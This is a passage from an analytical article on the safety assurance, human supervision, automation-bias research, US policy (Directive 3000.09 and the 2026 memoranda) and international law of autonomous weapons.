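| 4. Influential | Gives information that helps an operator decide, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing | Requirements and architecture |
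| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard | Nothing further |

Categories 1 to 4 also require tests aimed specifically at safety.

Suppose a program selects a track and orders a launcher to fire at it. The program is in category 1 if the launcher fires immediately, and in category 2 if there is a 40-second countdown during which an officer with separate information can cancel the launch. Both categories require the same analysis because a mistake could kill. The countdown would reduce the required analysis only if the hazard were less severe, such as one that could cause permanent injury but not death. Category 2 would then not require analysis of the code.

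To reach category 3, the software would have to wait for the officer to complete the command, and the system would need independent ways to catch a mistake. Programme managers have an incentive to claim this category because it means less work. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch, but they had about a minute, a poor radio link and little information besides the computer's label. A board that counted their approval as an independent safeguard would have asked for too little analysis of the software. Boards should ask the programme to show that crews can catch wrong targets in the time available.

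### Never by mistake, always when ordered

A weapon must never fire by mistake and always fire when ordered. Each safeguard against accidental firing can also block an ordered launch. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each lock lets through 1 in 100 accidental signals and wrongly blocks 1 in 200 ordered launches. The locks work independently.

| Locks | Accidental signal gets through | Ordered launch works |
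|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 98.5% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 98.0% |

The table understates the drawbacks of extra locks because it leaves out the time needed to release them. If each takes 20 seconds, three locks take a minute, which could be more than half of the time a Patriot crew has for an engagement. Some safeguards also fail more often in war. Launch codes sent from headquarters may not arrive, and a crew that has suffered casualties may not have the two people required to approve a launch. Reconnecting cables takes time, and doing it repeatedly wears out the connectors.

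These drawbacks are a good reason to keep an air-defence battery connected when it expects an attack, but not to leave a cruise missile connected for a road move in peacetime, when a delay of several minutes would have done almost no harm. The number of safeguards should therefore change with the weapon's state of readiness, and the launcher should enforce the change.

### Target recognition that learns from examples

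MIL-STD-882E assumes that engineers can write down what the software must do and then check the design and code against it. This does not fit well with a program that learns to recognise targets from example pictures. EASA addresses the same problem in civil aviation with learning assurance, but its 2025 and 2026 guidance does not cover weapons. Weapons also face an enemy who tries to make the examples misleading.

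Suppose a missile must distinguish ten types of vehicle in five kinds of weather against four backgrounds, which makes 200 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate for each combination is below one in 1,000, testers would need the missile to classify about 3,000 independent pictures of each without an error, or 600,000 in total. Much of that evidence would no longer apply if the enemy put a tarpaulin over a launcher or painted it like a civilian lorry.

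Developers can retrain the program on new pictures, but the board must then review it again. If the review takes six months and the enemy changes its camouflage every month, the military must choose between an outdated program and an unreviewed one. There is already strong pressure to shorten reviews, and a 2026 memorandum speeds them up for counter-drone weapons.

The learned program would be safer if it could only cancel an attack. A person would approve a target and an area, ordinary software would enforce those limits, and the learned program could call off the strike but never choose a new target. It might still fail to recognise a civilian lorry, but that strike would have gone ahead without the program too. More often, its mistakes would waste a missile. A board could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a program with so little authority, as long as the crew did not check targets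 less carefully because they expected the program to catch their mistakes.

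## Experiments on people who supervise automation

A review board that counts a crew's approval as a safeguard needs to know how often crews notice that the system has chosen the wrong target. Accident reports are a poor guide because they leave out the cases where a supervisor caught the mistake. Experimenters can instead plant a mistake and record who notices it.

Most of these experiments test for automation bias, which takes two forms. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice. Some experiments also find the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice and trust their own judgement.

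### A conflict the aid missed

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments in which experienced, fully qualified controllers used an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed Free Flight, a proposed arrangement that gives pilots more freedom to choose their own routes. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and with less mental effort with it than without it. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one conflict better without it.

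The participants were real controllers, so this is stronger evidence about control rooms than most of the research. But the second result concerns a single conflict, and controllers who leave more decisions to pilots may follow the traffic less closely than controllers do today.

An imperfect aid can still be better than none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller working alone misses 100 of every 1,000 conflicts. An aid misses only 10, but the controller has come to rely on it and notices just half of those. The controller is now five times as likely to miss a conflict that the aid has missed (50% instead of 10%), but together they miss only 5 in 1,000, fewer than either would alone. The controller would do better alone only if the aid missed more than 200. This assumes that the controller acts on every conflict the aid reports, which would become less likely if the aid raised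 many false alarms.

In another experiment, reported by General Aviation News (2009), Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, the people who had worked with more of it were less able to detect collisions. The participants had learned the task for the experiment, so experienced controllers might recover better.

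### Retargeting a missile in flight

The US Navy designed the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile so that an operator could redirect it to a new target after launch. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, far too many for one person to compare without help. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to redirect.

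Sixty-four engineering students took part after about an hour and a half of training and a qualifying quiz. Each received a printed table showing which missiles could reach a new target and how much time remained to redirect each one. In one of two trials, the table also had circles that ranked the three candidate missiles. For half the students, the top recommendation was wrong because the computer's formula left out intelligence information that the students had.

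The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations but were no more accurate overall. Those who received wrong advice made more mistakes than those who received correct advice. They took no longer to decide, which suggests that many never noticed that the advice conflicted with the intelligence.

The evidence is limited because students made one decision on paper under each condition, and no real missile was involved. The experiment also compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it does not show whether wrong advice was worse than none. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that included a condition without advice, with pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. The pilots did better with a computer's advice than without it when the advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong.

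In response, Cummings and Guerlain designed the next version so that the computer found every missile that could reach the target, which is tedious work with a definite answer, but did not recommend one. They planned to reconsider adding recommendations once they knew more about how operators decide.

Time pressure probably makes operators use such aids more. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues asked people to match missiles with missions. Participants used the automation more often under time pressure, but their strategies for the task did not change significantly.

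### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either "extensively" tested and trained or still in testing.

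People who knew a moderate amount about AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the probability was about 25% for them, 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. The researchers think people with a little knowledge are overconfident about what AI can do.

However, the 25% includes changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so it measures deference, not harm. During practice, with no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five. That is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer. The advice was no better than guessing either, because the experimenters made it right or wrong at random.

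In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of rounds, and the survey group did so in 9.0%.

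Those percentages apparently include rounds in which the AI was right. Since it was wrong about half the time, the cadets followed roughly 8% of the wrong advice they received, and the public followed 18%. The paper's statistical model gives almost the same figures.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discounted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The counts do not support this conclusion well. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 easier rounds should have included AI advice. This is close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues count, so they must have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right had nothing to change, but they still seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

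The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice (77%), about 59 of those rounds began with a wrong answer. The cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 29 of these, so they rejected roughly half of the corrections that would have helped them. This estimate is based on small numbers, but it suggests that aversion to the AI's advice is a problem even in a group that resists bad advice well.

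The paper suggests that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' advantage. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task than the public, whose practice scores averaged 52%. They took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common, and all had volunteered. The difference remains when the model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but these adjustments cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from that of its student selection. The cadets were also not yet officers, and they were not tested under working conditions such as monitoring radar at the end of a night shift.

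Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. This overstates what Aegis did, since it showed the right data but left the identification to the crew.

### Why supervisors miss mistakes

The first reason is that failures are rare. If a conflict aid misses one conflict in 1,000 and a controller handles 20 conflicts on each of 200 shifts a year, the aid will miss about four a year. In the other 3,996 cases, a controller who searches independently finds nothing new, and it is hard to keep searching carefully after months of this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

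Experiments probably understate this effect. Experimenters can't keep controllers in a laboratory for months to wait for a few failures, so they make the aid fail much more often than it would in service. Some participants may also expect a trick. But real controllers and crews have a much stronger motive to be careful.

A supervisor may also lose track of the traffic. A controller who gives every instruction remembers which aircraft are climbing and why, but one who has only been watching for a long time has to work this out from the screen. At three seconds per aircraft, checking 15 aircraft takes 45 seconds, which is most of the available time if short-term conflict alert warns only a minute ahead.

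Skill loss develops more slowly, as people stop practising the work that the machine does. Cummings and Guerlain list it among the known drawbacks of automation, but their experiment could not measure it, because students who made two decisions in an afternoon had no time to lose their skills. Measuring skill loss requires following the same controllers or crews for months or years.

Deference is different because it can affect someone who is alert, skilled and looking at the right information. The students with the missile table could see the intelligence and still tended to choose the recommended missile. Organisations can encourage deference, as the US Army did when it trained Patriot crews to trust the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also attributes deference to the design of displays and controls, which can mislead even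 highly trained users such as pilots.

### Advice in the controller's own style

Some European researchers have studied the opposite problem, in which controllers reject good advice because they would have solved the conflict differently. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, explored whether controllers accept automation more readily when its solutions match their individual style. One controller might prefer to turn the slower aircraft behind the faster one, while another would change its level. The work was part of MUFASA, a project in the SESAR research programme. A later project, MAHALO, studied whether a machine-learning tool should copy the controller's style or explain its own.

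Matching could reduce how often controllers reject good advice, and familiar solutions should be quicker to check. However, a controller who tends to overlook aircraft approaching from below would get a tool trained to do the same, and its proposals would look right to the controller because both had overlooked the same aircraft. This would be a common-mode failure between the machine and its supervisor. Researchers should therefore measure how many bad proposals controllers reject, as well as how many proposals they accept. The controllers who read the plans of Project Bluebird's agents could not accept or reject them.

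### A time budget for a veto

Even an attentive supervisor needs time. Suppose a computer selects a target and starts a countdown, and an officer can cancel the launch until it ends. The averages below are invented:

- notice that the computer has selected a target: 6 seconds
- understand the situation, by reading the track's height, speed and IFF status and comparing it with known flights: 14 seconds
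- decide whether to cancel: 5 seconds
- find and press the right control: 3 seconds.

The total is 28 seconds. A countdown of 28 seconds would be too short about half the time, because people are sometimes slower than average. If the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the chance of finishing in time is:

| Countdown | Officer finishes in time |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4% |
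| 20 seconds | 21% |
| 40 seconds | 88% |
| 60 seconds | 99.9% |

The shortest and longest countdowns match the 10 to 60 seconds given earlier for a Patriot crew's decision. Within that range, a veto can be anything from almost useless to almost always possible.

An officer who finishes a check in time may still get the answer wrong. If the officer recognises 60% of wrong targets when there is time to check, and has a 0.88 chance of finishing within a 40-second countdown, the officer would veto only about 53% of them (0.88 × 0.60). If two targets appear together and the officer checks one after the other, the second check ends after 56 seconds on average, and the chance of finishing it within 40 seconds is about 13%.

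What the launcher does when time runs out also matters. If it needs an officer's approval, a slow response prevents the launch and may let a real missile through. If the officer can only veto a launch, a slow response lets the launcher fire, possibly at an airliner. These designs are adjacent levels, 5 and 6, on the ten-level scale of automation that Cummings and Guerlain use, even though a distracted officer has opposite effects in each.

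Understanding the situation takes longer than any other step, so a faster cancel button would help very little. A crew that already knows which friendly aircraft are due back can do much of the checking before the countdown starts. The missile table that Cummings and Guerlain tested also showed the time remaining for each choice, so an operator could see which decision was most urgent.

### What might help

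One possible remedy is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the machine's. Both aircraft-identification experiments did this, and the cadets resisted most of the wrong advice. But neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether the order made the difference. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs encourage people to think critically about the advice and verify it independently. Asking for the person's judgement first is the most promising remedy for decisions that allow a minute or more. With ten seconds, the person would have no time to compare the two answers.

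Training people on failures has less direct support. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people stay more careful when they have seen an aid's accuracy vary, and a simulator can show a trainee more failures in a day than a reliable aid would produce in a year. The cadets' results are also encouraging, but the cadets had general military and AI education, not practice with this aid's mistakes. A proper test would train half the participants with planted failures, give the other half the same number of hours of ordinary practice, and check both groups several months later.

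Evidence is mixed on whether automated aids should show their uncertainty. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the matched public sample responded almost the same way to both. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a false label. Similarly, if an aid shows "95% certain" but is right only 70% of the time, it will mislead careful users most. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, on cockpit traffic warnings, concluded that more research was needed on the possible benefits of alerts that show likelihood.

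Showing controllers more clearly why the aid predicts a conflict may be more useful than giving them a percentage. In *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, Parasuraman and Metzger (2005) expected such a display to help, partly because controllers would have to search less. But according to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

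Rotating people back to manual work should preserve skill and attention, and Sethumadhavan's results give some reason to try it. In live traffic, however, it could cause more missed conflicts than it prevents. In the earlier example, the controller and the aid together missed 5 conflicts in 1,000. If the controller handled one conflict in ten without the aid, they would miss 10 of those 100. Rotation would then double the total number of misses, even if the practice helped the controller catch all the aid's mistakes in the other 900.

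Manual practice should therefore take place in a simulator, or in live traffic with the aid running in the background and warning only about conflicts the controller has missed. If the controller missed 100 of 1,000 conflicts and the aid independently missed 1% of those, both would miss only one. But the controller would have to do all the searching, and might still relax if they knew the aid was there. The warning would also have to come early enough for the controller to turn an aircraft.

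## Directive 3000.09 and the talks on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon's design to leave operators and their commanders room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

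The directive does not define the appropriate level of human judgment. It could mean that a commander approves every target, or only that a commander decides hours earlier where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks. But requiring a person to approve every shot would make some ship defences unusable, because they have only seconds to work.

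Lawfare explains that Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of weapon and only sets out which ones need an extra review. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many Pentagon colleagues wrongly thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while some campaigners thought the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, suggest which to attack first, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

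The operator may select a group instead of a single target, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the operator has selected only a type of target.

An operator's ability to stop a weapon does not change its category. Patriot is therefore semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode but autonomous in automatic mode. The directive calls an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop "operator-supervised".

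| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a target the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's close-in gun that shoots at incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, under an exemption |
| Loitering munition that circles an area and selects its own target | Autonomous | Yes |
| Attack missile whose operator can abort by data link | Semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target, autonomous if the missile does | Only if the missile chooses |

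Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. They still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's field of view. This can fail. The seeker on the Patriot interceptor that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 found a friendly jet where the crew expected a missile.

A loitering munition is not always autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that one can wait for the right moment to hit a target that a person has already designated. The data link in the last example lets the operator cancel an attack, but it does not show whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

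The word "select" causes the most trouble. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether it meant "detect" or "select". The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group, but that leaves hard cases. An operator who sees a radar truck on video, marks it and launches a munition has selected the target. If the operator only suspects that a radar truck is somewhere in a valley and tells the munition to find it, the munition makes the identification, even though the order sounds almost the same.

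The definition is also very broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that it covers ordinary systems that have been in service for decades. A ban on the whole category would therefore include the guns that protect warships from missiles, which is one reason diplomats have looked for a way to divide it.

### Tests, displays and three signatures

Developers must test both kinds of weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for new instructions. If engineers later change the software, they must check that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature.

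The rules for displays address several of the failures in earlier cases. A display must clearly show the system's status, which actions the operator has to perform, and which the system will perform itself. In 2003 the Patriot director ordered the launchers to "ready" without realising that the system would then fire by itself. Gettysburg's crew did not know that their IFF was failing. The directive gives testers grounds to reject displays that do not meet these rules, though it cannot guarantee that every display will be good.

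The directive defines "failure" to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, as well as broken equipment and enemy jamming. Unintended attacks have to fall to "acceptable levels", for which the directive sets no number. It does not require the lowest possible risk, which would mean never firing.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military uses them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must both agree each time, along with the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use. They check, among other things, the tests, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The deputy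 secretary of defense can waive the whole process for urgent military need.

It is hard to judge how well this works. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon may have developed nothing that needed one, or programmes may have stayed within the exemptions to avoid it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has since disclosed little about which weapons it reviews.

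### The exemption for sudden attacks

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review. Neither do autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers. The most important exemption covers an autonomous weapon that meets four conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop it.
- Its intended targets are equipment, not people.
- It defends a base with people on it, or a crewed ship or vehicle. (A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed ones.)
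- The attack leaves very little time, or involves too many weapons at once for the defenders to handle.

The exemption makes sense for a ship's gun. The crew may die if the gun fires too late, its range is short, and navies have used such guns for decades. But the exemption would also seem to cover Patriot in automatic mode when defending a base against ballistic missiles. Because the exemption depends on the intended target, it would still apply if friendly aircraft were at risk. The weapons that leave a supervisor the least time can therefore be exempt from the most senior review.

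The definition of an operator-supervised weapon could limit this exemption, because the operator must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the invented time budget for a veto, an officer had only a 4% chance of finishing a check within ten seconds. A weapon that could hit an airliner in that time is hard to call operator-supervised, and should lose the exemption. A programme manager could reply that the officer could still switch it off after the first wrong shot. That might be enough if the shot only wasted ammunition, but not if it destroyed an airliner. The Pentagon could settle the question by requiring programmes that claim the exemption to measure how often operators stop a wrong engagement in time.

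### A rewrite ordered for September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Press reports on its drone policy from the three months after the deadline do not mention a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest publicly known. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without saying so, as it did in April with its targeting doctrine.

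That doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, future warfare may be so fast that American forces need "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes the future.

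Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December on a one-page memorandum dated 30 November. It sets these dates:

- 31 December 2026: discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress
- 7 January 2027: send the president a nominee for commander
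- 1 October 2027: reach initial operating capability.

The command is still a proposal. The president can create it and then notify Congress, but the Senate must confirm a four-star commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). A rival plan from the Senate Armed Services Committee would also give such a command authority over operational testing. That could speed up testing, but the command would then help judge whether drones were ready while under orders to field them quickly.

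### Ten days for the lawyers

Hegseth's other important memorandum, signed on 28 September and corrected on 5 November, covers weapons that shoot down or jam drones. It bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to a Pentagon statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The rules for using these weapons in operations stay the same.

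The memorandum also requires any official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the applicant must tell the secretary's office (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Officials are to give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.

The case for speed is strong because small drones are cheap and change quickly, and unidentified ones have flown over American bases. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that delays and refusals must now be recorded as a "risk of inaction". This corrects a bias toward caution, because an official who approves a bad weapon may face an inquiry, while nobody may ever connect a death to a weapon that arrived six months late.

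A calculation with invented numbers shows when a repeated review is worthwhile. Suppose a counter-drone gun saves two lives a year, the review delays it by six months, and the worst fault would destroy an airliner with 100 people aboard. The delay would lead to one expected death, so the review saves lives on average only if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the airliner accident. The chance is probably much lower than 1% for an identical gun at a second desert base, but it could easily be higher than 1% if the second base is next to an airport.

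The limit on repeated reviews is reasonable if officials interpret "material change" broadly enough. At Dhahran in 1991, only Patriot's running time had changed, so someone checking the configuration would have found nothing new. The pressure on officials who refuse requests may matter more than the exact wording, since approving a request is now much easier than rejecting it.

Directive 3000.09 exempts an automatic gun from senior review if it protects a staffed base from drones and an operator can stop it. The safety and legal reviews are then among the main checks left before soldiers use the gun, and the memorandum speeds up both.

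Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised a similar objection to the 90-day rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and whether it had analysed the risks properly. He also warned that an enemy might trigger an accident with a hastily built weapon to make allied countries restrict American bases or flights.

Government auditors have found evidence that supports some of this concern. In October GAO published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of ten posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).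 Ten projects are too few to describe the whole programme, and some were at an early stage. But Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for weapons, so uncertainty about monitoring is worrying in any project that is building one.

Suppliers have also objected to the faster use of AI in weapons. In February and March the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Trump's June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can, without approval, disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on. Commanders have good reason to want this, but it also removes a possible check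 from outside the military.

### Attacks without a data link

The most practical argument for autonomy comes from the war in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish an attack alone is therefore much more useful. A drone that attacks without a link is not necessarily choosing whom to kill, although reports of such attacks are often taken as proof that it is.

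In the most common arrangement, a pilot marks a target on video and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. Manufacturers sell this equipment openly and both sides use it. Under the American definitions such a drone is semi-autonomous, but the pilot's judgement can be out of date by the time it strikes. If a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses its link 900 metres from the target, it strikes 30 seconds after the pilot last had control, and a civilian car may have arrived in the meantime.

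Claims that drones select their own targets are less certain. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Saker was in a position to know, but it was also selling the drones, and no independent investigator has confirmed any of the attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its own targets. It published details of the drone's components, including a small computer suitable for AI. These components make the claim plausible but don't show whether a person chose the target in a particular attack.

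Both countries therefore likely have drones that can select targets, and some of these drones have probably done so in combat. How often this happens is unknown. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show what part a person played in an attack. To establish this, investigators would need the drone's instructions and records, which an explosion usually destroys.

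### What a legal review can establish

The main international rule on checking new weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a country that develops or buys a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary review before development and another before use.

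The reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians may still be lawful in some places, such as the open sea far from any shipping. The reviewer can approve it for those conditions only, much as a regulator limits an aircraft system to an operational domain.

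A lawyer can answer most of these questions about a rifle from its design, but the answers for a weapon that identifies targets by itself depend on its error rates, so the lawyer needs test results. Showing that an error rate is low takes thousands of trials, which nobody can arrange in ten days. The American time limit starts only when the lawyer has the necessary information, which is a useful protection if lawyers can insist that this information includes test results.

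A weapon that passes review can still be used in an unlawful attack. The commander must still compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage and take feasible precautions. Both depend on the time and place of the attack. Even if the weapon identifies every tank correctly, one of them could be parked beside a school. Article 36 also leaves each government to judge its own weapons, and few publish their reviews.

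### Who is answerable for a machine's mistake

Under the law of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to machines, because a machine cannot commit a crime or be deterred by punishment. But commanders remain responsible for their own decisions. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town may be guilty of an unlawful attack, whatever the weapon's software does.

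Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone has behaved reasonably. The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known version of this "responsibility gap" argument in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way nobody intended or could have predicted. The programmer warned the army about the weapon's limits and did not control how it behaved in battle. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that if war is just only when somebody can be held responsible for wrongful deaths, using such weapons is unethical.

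One reply is that the commander chose to take a risk. People who fire artillery cannot predict where every shell will land either, but they are responsible for deciding that the danger was acceptable. This argument works well when the commander knew the error rate, but less well when tests suggested one mistake in 10,000 and the weapon then failed repeatedly in a situation no test had covered.

Another reply is that the three officials who approve a weapon under Directive 3000.09 could agree in advance to take responsibility for its mistakes, even if they were careful. This would encourage them to ask for better evidence, but punishing a careful official for bad luck is unfair, and criminal courts generally require some fault. Removing the official from the job would be easier to justify than imprisoning them.

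States can also be liable when no individual is guilty. A government can pay the victims' families without proof of who made the mistake, just as an employer may pay for an accident at work. Critics reply that compensation does not express blame and that victims often cannot obtain it. For example, a judge ended the lawsuit over Lieutenant White's death to protect military secrets.

Sparrow's argument is weaker than it seems, because human decisions can leave the same gap in responsibility. After Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the Navy found nobody negligent, although people had made every important decision. Autonomy could still widen the gap by dividing one decision among programmers, testers, buyers and commanders, each of whom can blame the others. Good records would reduce this problem. If a government recorded who accepted which test results and who chose the area for an attack,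 and shared those records with investigators, they could look for any careless decision.

### Two more years in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but diplomats disagree about whether these weapons also need their own protocol.

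Government experts worked on a two-tier draft. The versions circulated in 2025 would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because their effects were impossible to predict or limit. They would regulate the rest by limiting targets, area and duration and requiring human judgement and control. By November 2026 the experts had agreed on the elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be legally binding.

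The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a wider ban that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target people, and restrict the others (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). A ship's gun that shoots only at missiles would therefore remain legal, subject to limits. A loitering munition that targets tanks might too, but one that targets soldiers would not. Directive 3000.09 would allow a munition that targets soldiers if it passed the legal and senior reviews, which is probably the clearest difference between the two positions.

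About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine either supported a protocol or was prepared to accept one (LB.ua, *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН*, 2026), although few countries have more to gain from drones that resist jamming.

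The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and negotiators spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)). They gave the experts two more years to write an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

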